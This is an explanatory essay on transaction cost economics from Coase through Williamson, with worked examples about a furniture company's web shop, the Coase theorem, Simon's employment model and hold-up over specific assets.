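# Transaction Cost Economics from Coase to Williamson, and Which Costs of Coordination Are Necessary

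## What are transaction costs and coordination costs?

Transaction cost economics explains why some work passes between independent parties for a price while other work takes place inside firms, under a manager's direction. Its central idea is that arranging work has a cost beyond that of doing it, and that this cost depends on the arrangement. The British economist Ronald Coase proposed the idea in 1937, and the American economist Oliver Williamson built it into a theory with testable predictions from the 1970s onward. Both were writing about people, but similar costs now arise with AI agents, because someone still has to tell an agent what to do and find out whether it did it. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, using tools and dealing with others.

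### One job, three arrangements

Take a company that makes garden furniture and wants a web shop. Suppose the programming takes 300 hours, whoever does it.

The company can hire a freelancer for this one job. It then has to look through portfolios, call former clients and describe the shop in enough detail for an outsider to quote a price. The two sides negotiate the fee, the deadline and who will own the code. When the shop is ready, the company has to test it, but may not have anyone who can tell good code from bad. If the payment page breaks in the busiest week of spring, the freelancer may be busy elsewhere, or may charge more because nobody else understands the code.

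A three-year contract with a web agency reduces some of these costs. The agency learns the product range once, and the company does not have to look for an agency every time it needs a repair. But the contract is harder to write, because neither side knows what the company will be selling in three years or how its customers will want to pay. The two sides have to negotiate again over any change the contract does not cover. And if a better agency turns up in the second year, the company is still bound to the first one.

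The company can instead employ a programmer. A manager can then ask for a change in the morning and see work start that afternoon, without negotiating a new price. But the company has to pay for recruitment and for the hours the manager spends deciding what the programmer should do next, explaining it and checking the result. It also pays the programmer's salary in months when there is little work. The programmer may put in little effort, or may push for a complete rebuild using whichever tool would most improve their CV.

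Apart from the 300 hours, nearly everything in these accounts is a cost of arranging the work. Economists have terms for such costs, but writers use them loosely, so they need defining. A transaction is the transfer of a good, a service or a piece of work from one person, unit or stage of production to the next. *The Secret Life of Mundane Transaction Costs* (Langlois, 2005) quotes Williamson's description of a good or service crossing "a technologically separable interface". Money doesn't have to change hands, so a designer who passes finished page layouts to a programmer at the next desk has taken part in a transaction. A transaction cost is the cost of arranging and safeguarding an exchange, as distinct from the cost of production.

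In a market, independent parties deal with one another and either may walk away. The price mechanism is the way prices direct goods and labour to their uses without anyone giving orders. When programmers are scarce, for example, their rates rise and the companies that need them least stop trying to hire them. A firm is an organization that employs people and resources under common direction. Work inside it proceeds by hierarchy, in which a superior may direct the work and settle disputes. The agency contract lies between market and hierarchy, and economists call such arrangements hybrids. Governance structure is the general term for markets, hierarchies and hybrids.

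Coordination cost is the broadest of these terms. It covers everything people spend or lose in getting separate people or agents to act together, whether through a market, a firm or a software system. If two programmers at the same company each spend a week building a customer database because neither knew about the other's, the wasted week is a coordination cost, even though neither was trying to exchange anything.

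### Dahlman's list and Arrow's definition

The best-known list of transaction costs comes from Dahlman (1979), in *The Problem of Externality*. Dahlman took Coase's 1960 description of a market transaction and sorted its steps by the phases of an exchange. Search and information costs, such as those of reviewing the portfolios and calling former clients, come before the deal. Bargaining and decision costs arise in reaching the deal. Policing and enforcement costs come afterwards, and include those of testing the shop and, if it fails, getting the money back.

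*The Organization of Economic Activity* (Arrow 1969) had already defined transaction costs much more broadly, as the "costs of running the economic system", which arise under any way of allocating resources, including markets. In Arrow's account, production costs depend only on technology and tastes and would be the same in every economic system, whereas transaction costs can change with the way resources are allocated. Arrow named three sources of transaction costs. The first is excluding people who have not paid, and the second is communication and information, which includes learning the terms on offer. The third, which has no obvious place in Dahlman's list, is the time it takes to work out a good allocation. Even a planner with perfect information needs that time, and in the meantime people either trade on the wrong terms or wait.

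Whether transaction costs are defined narrowly or broadly determines which costs a comparison between hiring and buying includes. Dahlman's list follows a market exchange from beginning to end. If it is applied strictly to markets, it includes all the freelancer's costs but excludes most of the manager's hours with the employed programmer, so employment appears to have almost no transaction costs. Allen (1999), in *Transaction Costs*, a survey of the two usages, draws the extreme conclusion that if only market exchange creates transaction costs, an economy made up of one giant firm has none. The narrow definition works well enough for studying brokerage fees or the volume of trade in shares, but it is useless for asking whether a firm should hire or buy, because it leaves out most of the costs of managing employees.

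Even with a definition, the line between transacting and producing is hard to draw in practice. Allen recounts an attempt by the economic historians John Wallis and Douglass North to measure the whole transaction sector of the American economy. Inside firms, they counted the wages of people in occupations that mainly serve transactions. They estimated the sector at about 25 percent of the economy in 1870 and 40 percent in 1970. A critic, Lance Davis, showed that even small shifts in the line change the estimate. For example, a farmer both grows grain and sells it, and no census records how much of the day goes to each. The figures support the view that arranging work is a large part of economic life, but they are too sensitive to where the line is drawn to support much more than that.

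Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle (1990), *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, use the broad definition of transaction costs. They include the time and money that people spend on planning, negotiating and enforcing, as well as what they lose through bad joint decisions and slow responses to change. This is sensible, since a web shop that opens a season late because two departments could not agree has cost the company something, even if no invoice records it. But Milgrom and Roberts also see that the broad definition has its own weakness. Whenever an arrangement looks wasteful, its defender can reply that the observer has overlooked some transaction cost, and then no evidence can count against the theory. They add that production and transaction costs generally can't be treated as separate amounts and summed, since the way people organize work can affect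 how they produce. The 300 hours in the example were therefore a simplification, since an employee who knows the furniture business might need 250.

Dahlman followed the same reasoning to the uncomfortable conclusion that everything that exists is optimal. If smoke from a steel mill dirties a neighbouring laundry's washing and the laundry owner does not pay the mill to cut its smoke, then presumably bargaining would have cost more than clean washing is worth. Once that cost counts as a fixed constraint, the smoke is optimal. Anyone who claims that things could be better has to show that some other arrangement, or somebody with better information, could deal with the problem at lower cost.

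### Knowing what to do and getting it done

Dahlman thought the three-part list could be shorter. Search, bargaining and policing costs all arise because people lack information about whom they could trade with, what terms the other side would accept, and whether it will keep its word.

This account combines two problems that need different remedies. Even if the furniture company and its freelancer trusted each other completely and shared one bank account, the freelancer would not know that garden benches travel on pallets and cannot go by ordinary post. The company would not know which of its wishes would take an hour to program and which a month. They would still have to spend time talking to match their plans. Arrow remarks that the physical cost of sending information may be low, but that putting it into a form others can use, and those others' limited capacity to take it in, are major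 costs. We can call these information costs. They come from bounded rationality (the limits on foresight, attention and calculation in agents who intend to act rationally) and from the fact that different people know different things.

If instead both sides know exactly what a good shop looks like, but the freelancer earns the same fee for a worse one, the problem is conflicting interests. Incentive costs are what people spend on containing this conflict, or lose by failing to contain it. They are highest where there is opportunism, the pursuit of one's own interest by deceit, concealment or broken promises. Arrow describes a standard case from insurance, in which the insurer can see that a house has burned down but can't tell, without an investigation, whether bad luck or carelessness was to blame. Full cover gives the owner less reason to be careful, but with no cover the owner bears a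 risk that an insurer could bear better. The furniture company faces the same dilemma if it considers paying the freelancer by results, because disappointing sales could be due to the shop or to a wet spring.

Dahlman's view that ignorance underlies both still holds in part. If the company could watch and understand every keystroke, the freelancer could not get away with poor work. But Allen, drawing on the economist Yoram Barzel, points out that ignorance alone does not produce transaction costs. Robinson Crusoe was ignorant of a great deal on his island and had no transaction costs until Friday arrived. And if two people face a risk that both can observe and neither can influence, they can write a contract for each outcome. For transaction costs to arise, something has to stop them from doing this, such as one of them being able to change the odds without the other seeing.

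Arrow's example of land assembly lends further support to this view. A developer needs every one of a number of small plots, and the project is worth more than all the plots in their present use. Each owner can then demand the entire gain as the price of selling, so the deal may be delayed or never happen. More information may not help, since everyone may already know what the land is worth. Some game theorists would disagree, because in the solution associated with John Nash, rational bargainers reach the joint optimum and split the gain equally. Arrow wanted more analysis and evidence before accepting that conclusion.

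A commenter on the blog post *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm* (2010) made much the same distinction between the two kinds of cost. On this view, coordination is a problem only because rationality is bounded, but a theory of how people govern their dealings also needs opportunism, or at least conflicting motives. The distinction matters most when technology changes. A better way of sharing product data directly lowers information costs. It doesn't change the freelancer's wish to be paid more for less work, though it may make shirking easier to spot. The two kinds of cost are hard to separate in a real job, since the company tests the finished shop both because programmers make mistakes and because some of them cut corners.

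### Which costs would any arrangement have?

Arrow had asked a few years earlier which transaction costs can be avoided, in a debate about health insurance that Klaes (2000) reconstructs in *The History of the Concept of Transaction Costs*. In 1963 Arrow argued that markets leave many medical risks uninsured and that government should step in where they do. Dennis Lees and Robert Rice replied in 1965 that selling policies, filling in claims and keeping records all cost money, so incomplete cover might be what an efficient market would produce. Arrow accepted that these costs exist, but wrote that a reader who did not know the context might take the argument for a defence of the British national health system, in which they all disappear. Klaes adds the qualification that some administrative costs remain under any system. For Arrow, it mattered not only whether transaction costs exist but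 also "their escapability under alternative institutional arrangements". People can't avoid some costs, such as transport, however they organize the market, but they can avoid costs that belong to one mode of organization by switching to another.

Which costs of working together would exist under any arrangement, and which come from a particular arrangement, a particular technology or a human limit? In the web shop, the haggling over each change comes from the freelance arrangement and largely stops once the programmer is an employee. The hours spent reading portfolios may come from the technology of search. The manager's crowded week comes from a human limit. The cost of telling the programmer what the company sells seems harder to avoid, though it may still be avoidable. Under Arrow's 1969 definition, transaction costs are those that vary with the system, so a cost that stays the same in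 every system is strictly a production cost. The wider term, coordination cost, includes it.

A case from the grain trade, which Langlois takes from the historian William Cronon, shows how a new technology can remove one cost and only change the form of another. Before the railroad came to the American Midwest, farmers sold wheat in sacks that could be traced to their farms, so a farmer who sold bad grain damaged his reputation. Handling the sacks was laborious. One contemporary account, probably exaggerated, describes two or three hundred labourers and mules spending a couple of days on a shipment of 10,000 bushels. A large grain elevator of the railroad era could move 24,000 bushels an hour, but only by mixing everybody's wheat together, which left buyers without their means of judging quality. Chicago's grain exchange had to draw up grades, persuade farmers and buyers to use them, and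 appoint inspectors who certified the grain for a fee. The cost of lugging sacks mostly disappeared with the old technology, while the cost of assuring buyers that the wheat was sound became a large initial outlay for the standards and a fee for each later inspection.

### Commons, Coase and Williamson

Economists used the transaction as a unit of study before anyone spoke of transaction costs. John R. Commons (1931), in *Institutional Economics*, complained that earlier schools had built their theories on the relation of people to nature, with the commodity as the smallest unit. He wanted to begin with the relation of people to one another, so he made the transaction the smallest unit. In a bargaining transaction, the parties meet as legal equals and transfer ownership, as the company and the freelancer do. In a managerial transaction, a superior gives orders and a subordinate obeys. In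 a rationing transaction, a collective superior shares out benefits or burdens, as a board of directors does when it fixes the budget for the web shop. For Commons, every transaction contains conflict, because things are scarce; dependence, because each side needs what the other has; and order, because working rules make a settlement possible.

Coase's contribution in his 1937 article was to argue that firms exist because using the price mechanism is costly. The article does not use the phrase "transaction costs". Klaes traces the phrase to a 1950 paper by Jacob Marschak on why people hold money, and finds that Coase did not use it until 1974.

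Williamson joined the two lines by asking which governance structure suits each kind of transaction. In his 2009 Nobel lecture, he credited Commons with formulating the problem of economic organization in terms of "conflict, mutuality, and order". Williamson also adopted Arrow's definition of transaction costs and compared them to friction in a machine. Langlois objects that Williamson dropped the idea of friction almost at once and wrote mostly about opportunism between partners who have made investments they cannot easily move. The theory that became standard is mainly about incentive costs, and the everyday costs of finding, explaining and inspecting have received less attention than they deserve.

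## Why did Coase think firms exist?

According to The Economist's brief *Coase's theory of the firm*, Coase first set out his theory in 1932 as a lecturer in Dundee, after a year of visiting factories and businesses in the United States. He published it five years later.

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) starts from a view most economists of the time accepted, that the economic system "works itself". If one trade pays better than others, workers move into it until the difference disappears, without anyone telling them to. Inside a firm, however, a workman moves from department Y to department X because someone orders him to. Opponents of state planning argued that prices already coordinated the economy, yet every business in the market economy they defended was planning on a small scale. Coase quoted the economist D. H. Robertson's description of firms as "islands of conscious power"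 in an ocean of unconscious cooperation, and asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production.

Technology did not seem to require firms. In the Lancashire cotton industry, a weaver could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit. A department store could assign floor space to its sections or let them bid for it.

### The cost of using prices

Coase considered several other explanations before giving his own. Some people might enjoy taking orders and accept lower pay for it, but he thought most wanted to be their own master. Others might enjoy giving orders, but then bosses would be paying to do it, when they are usually paid for it. Maurice Dobb had argued that specialized work would be chaotic without firms to coordinate it, but Coase replied that prices already do this.

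Coase gave most attention to Frank Knight, who had attributed the firm to uncertainty. In Knight's account, somebody has to guess what customers will want, and confident people guarantee wages to cautious ones in return for the right to direct them. Coase answered that people with good judgement can sell it as advice, or profit from it by buying goods in advance. And a guaranteed payment doesn't require direction, since a contractor is paid an agreed sum for a finished job and decides how to do it. Coase thought firms would be unlikely without uncertainty, but he wanted to know why uncertainty should lead people to replace prices with orders.

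Coase himself thought firms exist because using prices is costly. People have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Specialists who sell price information can reduce the first cost, and the standard procedures of a produce exchange can reduce the second, but Coase held that neither would disappear altogether. This amounts to an early claim about a cost floor, a positive level below which a coordination cost does not fall however good the technology is, but he asserted it without much argument.

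In a firm, each worker makes one contract with the employer instead of separate contracts with everybody else on the job. Ten people who all work with one another would need 45 contracts, whereas an employer needs only ten to hire them all. But the kind of contract matters more than the number, because a company that bought from ten freelancers would also need only ten. In an employment contract, as Coase described it, the worker agrees to obey the employer's directions "within certain limits" in return for pay, and the contract need state only those limits.

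Coase argued that one long contract saves the cost of negotiating several short ones, but the longer it runs, the less the buyer can say in advance about what the work should be. The person supplying the service may not much mind which of several tasks comes up, while the buyer will mind but doesn't yet know which one to ask for. So the two agree on general terms and let the buyer decide the details later. Coase expected this mainly with labour, because the important points of an order for goods can usually be settled at the start.

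Coase compared his definition with the English law of master and servant. A master could tell a servant what to do, when and how, while an independent contractor owed only the result. Our furniture company's programmer is like the servant and its freelancer is like the contractor, although Coase admitted that direction is a matter of degree. A contract that set no limits on the employer's direction would be voluntary slavery, which the courts would not enforce.

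### Where the firm stops growing

Coase gave three reasons why a single firm doesn't run everything, even if direction saves the cost of using prices. As a firm grows, the cost of organizing each extra transaction may rise. The person in charge may make more mistakes about where to put people and materials. Some inputs may also become more expensive, for instance because able managers would rather run a small business of their own than a department of a large one. The first two problems get worse when the work is spread over a wide area, the tasks differ, or prices change often.

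The firm therefore expands until organizing one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out in the market or having another firm organize it. Suppose the furniture company needs five jobs done every month, and the production cost of each is the same whoever does it. Arranging to buy any one of them costs $500. Organizing the first inside costs $200 in management time and mistakes, but each further job costs more to organize because the same manager has to fit it in.

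| Job | Cost of organizing it inside | After invention A | After invention B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $200 | $160 | $100 |
| Second | $300 | $240 | $150 |
| Third | $450 | $360 | $225 |
| Fourth | $650 | $520 | $325 |
| Fifth | $900 | $720 | $450 |
| Cost of buying any one job | $500 | $250 | $400 |

At the original costs, the company should do three jobs itself and buy two, for a total coordination cost of $1,950. Coordination would cost $2,500 if the company either bought all five or did all five itself.

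Coase noticed that two firms may trade with each other even though either could organize that one step for less than the trade costs. The part of the rule about other firms explains why neither takes over the other. If the furniture company took over only the last stage of its web agency's work, it would still have to buy the stage before, so it could avoid the purchase only by running the whole agency. Suppose the agency's owner can organize that work for $2,000 a month, while the furniture manager, who is already busy, would need $2,600. A takeover would save the $500 cost of trading but add $600 in organizing costs, so the firms stay separate.

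In the main text, Coase wrote that the telephone and the telegraph would tend to make firms larger, because they make it cheaper to organize work at a distance. He corrected this in a footnote, where he noted that most inventions change both the cost of organizing and the cost of using prices. If the telephone reduces the cost of using prices more than the cost of organizing, it will make firms smaller. In the table, invention A cuts inside costs by 20 percent and market costs by 50 percent, so the company keeps only two of its three jobs. Invention B cuts inside costs by 50 percent and market costs by 20 percent, so the company takes on a fourth. If both costs had fallen by the same percentage, the boundary would not have moved. Yet the company's total coordination cost falls by about two-fifths with either invention, to $1,150 or $1,200. The size of firms is therefore a poor guide to how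 much coordination cost a technology has removed.

In another footnote, Coase describes a cost that even one giant firm would have. Retailing costs money because customers choose what they buy, and he thought some of that cost could be eliminated only by abolishing consumers' choice. If it were high enough, people might conceivably prefer rations, though they would then be getting something different rather than the same thing more cheaply.

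### The world without transaction costs

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) first supposed that the same costs did not exist. In his example, a cattle-raiser's steers stray onto a neighbouring farm. One steer destroys a ton of crops a year, two destroy three tons, and three destroy six. A ton sells for $1, so the third steer does $3 of additional damage.

If the cattle-raiser is liable for damage, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs. If he is not liable, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so he gives up that money by keeping it. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so the herd is the same size and the liability rule affects only who pays whom.

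Economists call this result the Coase theorem. Medema (2020) separates two claims within it. The first is that if people are rational and transacting is free, resources will go to efficient uses whoever starts with the rights. The second is that they will go to the same uses whoever starts with the rights. This also requires assuming, roughly, that changes in wealth do not affect what people want at the margin, and that everyone has the money to pay what something is worth to them. A poor farmer might refuse $1,000 for a meadow he owns, yet be unable to pay $1,000 for it if someone else owned it. Even the first claim depends on what "free" covers, since theorists have proved that bargaining can fail when each side has private information.

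In his 1960 article, Coase called the assumption of costless transactions "very unrealistic" and went on to drop it, but many readers took it as his picture of the real world. Pollock's *Coase on Being Misunderstood* quotes his complaint in 1988 that the costless world belonged to modern economics, and that he had been "hoping to persuade economists to leave" it. Suppose the third steer earns its owner $2 and destroys $3 of crops, and a bargain to remove it would cost $1.50. If the cattle-raiser is not liable, the steer stays, because removing it would gain the two neighbours only $1, less than the cost of the bargain. If he is liable and the farmer can easily collect, the steer goes. When bargaining is costly, then, the law can affect how the land is used. Friedman's *Postscript to Coase* quotes a talk in which Coase made this point about economic performance in general.

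Combining the farm and the herd in one firm is another way to resolve the conflict. A single owner would compare the $2 with the $3 and sell the steer, without having to bargain with anyone. If bargaining cost nothing, the merger would achieve nothing, and firms would have no advantage over markets. In practice, a merger may save the cost of a bargain, but running a mixed business has its own costs, and no firm could sensibly take in everyone affected by a factory's smoke.

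Coase described government as "a super-firm (but of a very special kind)", because it can give orders without first buying anyone's consent. But government administration costs money, political pressure affects its decisions, and a general rule will sometimes apply to cases it doesn't fit. Doing nothing may therefore be the cheapest option. By Dahlman's test, the neighbours' lost dollar is an avoidable cost only if some real arrangement can recover it for less than a dollar.

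### Does an employer have any power that a customer lacks?

Coase's account depends on the employer's right to direct employees. In 1972, the American economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that this right was special. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, they compared an employer who tells a secretary to type a letter with a customer who tells a grocer to supply tuna instead of bread. In their view, a dissatisfied employer can only fire the secretary or go to court, just as a dissatisfied customer can only change grocers or go to court.

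Alchian and Demsetz explained the firm by team production instead. When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, nobody can tell from the weight loaded how hard each one worked. A man who slacks bears only part of the loss, so both are tempted to slack. One solution is for somebody to specialize in watching them. The team pays the others agreed wages and lets the watcher keep whatever is left, which gives him a reason not to slack too. The watcher also makes a contract with each member and can replace any of them, and that set of contracts is the firm.

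Alchian and Demsetz's theory is about incentive costs, whereas Coase had written mostly about the costs of finding prices and making agreements. It fits the loading gang better than the furniture company, which may employ a single programmer whose work is easy to tell from everyone else's. The economist Bruno Tinel, in *What does remain from Alchian and Demsetz’ contribution to the theory*, finds that later writers cited their article constantly but used little of it beyond the short passage on employment.

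*Coase and Simon Got It Right, Alchian and Demsetz Got It Wrong* (Klein, 2006) includes two replies to that passage. Williamson replies that courts will hear a dispute between the furniture company and its agency, but generally leave a dispute between two of the company's departments for the company to settle. Oliver Hart replies that when a contract is incomplete, meaning that it does not cover every circumstance that may arise, whoever owns the assets decides what happens to them in the circumstances it leaves out. A programmer who loses a job also loses access to the code and the servers, while a grocer who loses a customer still has the shop, so the employer has a threat that the customer does not.

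Joe Mahoney, commenting on Klein's post, argued that each side was right about its own model. A boss has nothing left to decide if contracts cover everything, but somebody must have the right to decide whatever they leave out. Klein agreed, adding that the complete-contract model was less realistic. That seems a fair resolution, and it favours Coase, because the employment contract he described was deliberately incomplete.

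Herbert Simon had already modelled such a contract in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951). In a sales contract, the parties agree in advance on the task and the price, whereas in an employment contract they agree on a wage and a set of permitted tasks, the worker's "area of acceptance", from which the boss chooses later. Simon asked when rational parties would prefer the employment contract and what limits they would put on the boss's authority.

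In a made-up example, the furniture company needs either a new catalogue page or a repair to the payment system each month, with equal probability. The job it needs is worth $500 and the other is worth $300. The programmer's effort costs $200 for the page and $220 for the repair. If the company contracts for the page in advance, the page is worth $400 on average, so the joint gain is $200. If the programmer is an employee, the manager can wait to see which job is needed and always choose the one worth $500. The effort then costs $210 on average, so the joint gain is $290.

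If repairs mean working through the night, which costs the programmer $450, the manager will still order them because the wage is the same either way. The joint gain then falls to $175, less than under the sales contract, so both parties can do better with a contract that rules out night work. Employment is therefore most attractive when the employer is uncertain which tasks will be needed and the worker is nearly indifferent among them, much as Coase wrote in 1937.

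A third option is for the company to wait until it knows which job it needs and then hire a freelancer for it. This would also yield $290, less the cost of finding the freelancer and agreeing on a price. If that cost were zero, employment would have no advantage. Simon's comparison shows the value of deciding late, but we need Coase's transaction costs to explain why the parties don't negotiate a new price each time.

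Authority also depends on what the employee can withhold. Baudry and Tinel draw on later work showing that employees change the balance of power when they build up specific skills and resources, such as a programmer who is the only one who understands the shop's code. *Hierarchy and Protestant Ethic*, a conference paper from August 2026, goes further and treats Simon's model as a formal study of social domination. At the least, a worker's area of acceptance need not reflect indifference, since someone with no other job offers will put up with more.

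In 1988 Coase called his use of the employment relationship as the archetype of the firm one of the main weaknesses of his article, because it gave an incomplete picture and directed attention to the wrong things. Tadelis and Williamson (2011) make a related criticism in *Theories of Firm and Market Organization*. A large company may have dozens of lawyers on its staff and also buy advice from law firms, whose lawyers are employees too. Since employees do the work in both cases, employment contracts can't explain why the company handles some of its legal work in-house and buys the rest.

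### Is the theory circular?

Alchian and Demsetz, and later Milgrom and Roberts, complained that the idea of transaction costs was so flexible that it could explain anything after the fact, a charge that Tadelis and Williamson repeat. If a firm makes its own packaging, an economist can infer that buying it would have cost more. In the table above, we started with the costs and derived the firm's boundary from them. An observer of a real firm usually sees only the boundary, and if the costs have to be inferred from it, no observation could show that the marginal rule is wrong.

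In 1972, Coase described his 1937 article as "much cited but little used". In his 1991 Nobel lecture, he partly blamed this neglect on how economists saw their subject. He quoted Lionel Robbins, once his head of department, who treated the organization of a business as an internal matter and held that prices and costs governed production. Tadelis and Williamson also blame Coase's method, because he had recommended the ordinary tools of economic analysis and nobody could see how to apply them to transactions that differed so much.

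The marginal rule by itself is circular, but the 1937 article also contains a prediction that can be tested. Coase observed that a sales tax falls on exchanges between firms but not on the same transfers within a firm, so it should make firms larger. Researchers can measure the tax rate independently of firm size and then check whether firms grow when it rises. The telephone is a harder case. Unless someone measures its effect on both the cost of using the market and the cost of organizing within a firm, the theory is equally consistent with larger and smaller firms.

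Most transaction costs are harder to look up than a tax. Williamson therefore used features of a transaction that an outsider can observe to predict when its costs would be high, without measuring the costs themselves. The most important of these features is how much value an investment would lose if its owner had to move it to another use or partner. Tadelis and Williamson cite a 2008 count of more than 900 empirical tests of the resulting theory. The count rebuts the complaint that nobody could test the theory, but it doesn't show how many of the tests supported it.

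## What makes some transactions costlier than others, according to Williamson?

In a 1971 article, Williamson asked why manufacturers make some components and buy others. *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) extended the argument to other kinds of contract, and *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) set out the whole framework. It combines two assumptions about people with three attributes of transactions, and a transaction becomes expensive to govern only when several of these occur together.

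### Two assumptions about people

The first assumption is bounded rationality, which Williamson took from Simon. In *Why Law, Economics, and Organization?*, Williamson (2005) says the main lesson of bounded rationality is that every complex contract is incomplete. The furniture company's three-year contract with its web agency is an example.

The second assumption is opportunism, which Williamson defined as "self-interest seeking with guile". A supplier who is merely self-interested asks for the highest price it can get, but describes the goods truthfully and delivers them. An opportunistic supplier may hide a defect before the deal or falsely claim a breakdown after it. Williamson's definition includes lying and stealing, but he thought subtler deceit was more common.

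Williamson thought that some people are opportunistic some of the time, and that outsiders can rarely tell in advance which ones. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he accepted that most people keep their promises most of the time, and that some do more than they promised. Problems arise in the exceptions, when something happens that the contract doesn't cover and a lot of money depends on who gives way.

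The other extreme is to assume that people simply obey, as the citizens of utopias are often supposed to. Williamson thought this even less realistic than the standard economic assumption of honest self-interest. He remarked that robots do obey without social conditioning, though only "within a limited range of responsiveness".

### Three attributes of transactions

Asset specificity is the degree to which an investment loses value if its owner has to move it to another use or trading partner. Williamson called it "the big locomotive" behind the theory's predictions. Alchian went further and wrote that without it "there is no known reason for firms to exist". That seems too strong, because in Simon's model the company gains from having an employee even though nobody has made a specific investment, as long as negotiating a new contract every month costs something.

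A cost is specific if the company can't recover it when a particular relationship ends, whether its accounts list the cost as fixed or variable. A delivery truck is a fixed cost, but the company can sell it to almost anyone. The wages the company pays while a new clerk learns its peculiar ordering system may count as a variable cost, but it can't recover them if the clerk leaves.

In 1985, Williamson distinguished four kinds of asset specificity. An asset has site specificity if its owner has put it next to another stage of production to save on transport or inventory, and moving it would be very expensive, as with a sawmill built beside the furniture factory. Equipment such as a die, the metal tool that presses a part into shape, has physical specificity if it is designed for one product. Human specificity often comes from learning on the job, like the programmer's knowledge of the web shop's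 code. A dedicated asset is ordinary capacity that a supplier adds for one large customer and couldn't fill if that customer left. By the time of the Nobel lecture, Williamson had added brand names, which a careless franchisee can damage, and timing, which matters when another printer could do the same job but not by tomorrow morning.

The kinds of asset specificity matter because their remedies differ. Neighbouring plants usually end up with one owner, since they will depend on each other for as long as they last. Human asset specificity favours employment over a series of separate contracts. With a dedicated asset, the two firms may stay independent but make themselves equally exposed, for instance by each buying something from the other.

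The second attribute is uncertainty. Some of it comes from events that neither side controls, such as a jump in the price of steel. Williamson was more interested in behavioural uncertainty, which comes from not knowing what the other side will do or whether its account of events is true. Suppose a contract entitles the buyer to extra deliveries when demand is strong. If nobody else can observe demand, the buyer can claim it is strong whenever they want extra deliveries.

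Uncertainty does little harm when assets are general, because a company unhappy with the outcome can find another partner. When assets are specific, greater uncertainty leaves more gaps in the contract and gives the parties more occasions to argue.

Frequency, the third attribute, determines whether a special arrangement for handling such arguments is worth its cost. Two firms that trade every week can spread the cost of a joint committee or a merger over many transactions. A company that builds one factory in twenty years also needs protection but can't justify a permanent arrangement. Williamson expected such a company to rely on an outsider, such as an arbitrator or, in a building contract, the architect, who serves as a fairly independent expert.

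### Why one hazard alone is not enough

Williamson removed the hazards one at a time to show how they depend on one another. If people could foresee everything, dishonest partners and specific assets would cause no trouble, because the parties could agree at the start on what to do in every event. He called this a world of planning.

In a world of promise, where people have limited foresight but are honest, they could sign an incomplete contract with a general clause committing each side to disclose relevant information, act to maximize their joint profit, and divide the gain in an agreed ratio. If people were neither far-sighted nor honest but their assets were general-purpose, competition would protect them because anyone treated badly could leave. The parties need governance, meaning some way of settling what the contract left open, only when limited foresight, opportunism and specific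 assets occur together.

Transactions also become costlier when circumstances change, because a change can give either side grounds for reopening the deal. If circumstances never changed, a court could simply enforce the original terms.

In 1984 Langlois objected that opportunism was redundant in this scheme, because it would be harmless if people had unlimited rationality. Williamson agreed that it would be harmless in that case, but replied that the argument works just as well in reverse, since limited rationality would cause no contractual trouble among honest people. He admitted in a footnote that honest people with limited foresight would still miss opportunities and notice some mistakes too late. But he thought they would do so whether they worked in one firm or several, so these losses gave no reason for firms to merge.

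Williamson departs furthest from Coase here. The losses in the footnote are information costs, and Coase had thought that a firm could save some of these, such as the cost of discovering prices. Williamson noted the difference himself, writing that Coase had implicitly allowed for bounded rationality but had not mentioned opportunism.

### From many bidders to one

Ten suppliers may bid for a contract. If the work needs no specific investment, the winner must keep matching what the other nine would offer or lose the business. But if the winner builds special tools and its staff learn the customer's habits, the other nine can no longer compete on equal terms, and the customer can't replace the winner cheaply. Williamson called this change from many bidders to two parties that depend on each other the fundamental transformation. It can happen gradually, without anyone deciding on it. Many freelancers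 could have taken over the furniture company's web shop in the first week, but after two years only one understands it.

Suppose the furniture company needs a metal bracket for a new bench. All figures are in thousands of dollars. The supplier has to spend 100 on a die that would be worth only 30 elsewhere. Pressing the brackets will cost another 20, and the company has promised to pay 130, so the supplier expects a profit of 10.

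Once the die exists, the supplier has already spent the 100. If it walks away, it can sell the die for 30. If it stays, it gets the price minus the running costs of 20, so it will stay for any price of 50 or more. The company can find some excuse for not paying 130 and offer 50. The supplier can do no better by refusing, because it loses 70 on the whole project either way.

Once an investment has been made, its quasi-rent is the amount the asset earns in its present use above what it would earn in its next best use. Here that is 130 minus 50, or 80. Hold-up is the use of a partner's sunk, specific investment to force better terms, and the company can take at most 80 this way.

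*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) analysed the problem in these terms, using the example of a printing press. A publisher pays the owner of a press $5,500 a day, of which $1,500 covers operating costs. The press would be worth $1,000 a day elsewhere, so the quasi-rent is $3,000 a day. But a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands, so the first publisher can't push the price below $3,500 and can take at most $2,000 of the quasi-rent. An asset's owner therefore has some protection if somebody else wants to use it on the spot, even if moving it would be ruinous.

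The supplier can also hold up the buyer. If the benches must be in the shops by April and nobody else could deliver brackets before June, the supplier can announce in March that its costs have unexpectedly risen. Klein and colleagues thought the press owner's threat might be more realistic, because a newspaper loses so much when its press stops. Going to court may not help, because an invented breakdown is hard to disprove and the delay is part of the threat.

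If the company takes 80 from the supplier, the money has only changed hands. The waste comes from what people do to protect themselves, such as keeping standby equipment and larger stocks, and making less specific investments. Suppose the supplier could make the brackets on general machinery, without a die, for a total of 150 instead of 120. If fear of hold-up leads it to do so, the extra 30 is a real loss.

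The supplier could instead build the die and charge for the risk. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the company will cut the price to 50, it needs a promised price of about 143 to break even on average. If it thinks the chance is above 30 percent, it needs more than 150, and general machinery is cheaper. The company therefore pays more because the supplier distrusts it, even if it never meant to cheat. It can lower the price by offering a safeguard, such as a payment if it cancels the order. Williamson warned that a buyer can't expect a low price without offering a safeguard.

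For the bracket, a simpler remedy than a merger is for the company to buy the die itself, which removes most of the hazard. The supplier then has only its running costs at stake, and if it asks for more money, the company can take the die to another workshop.

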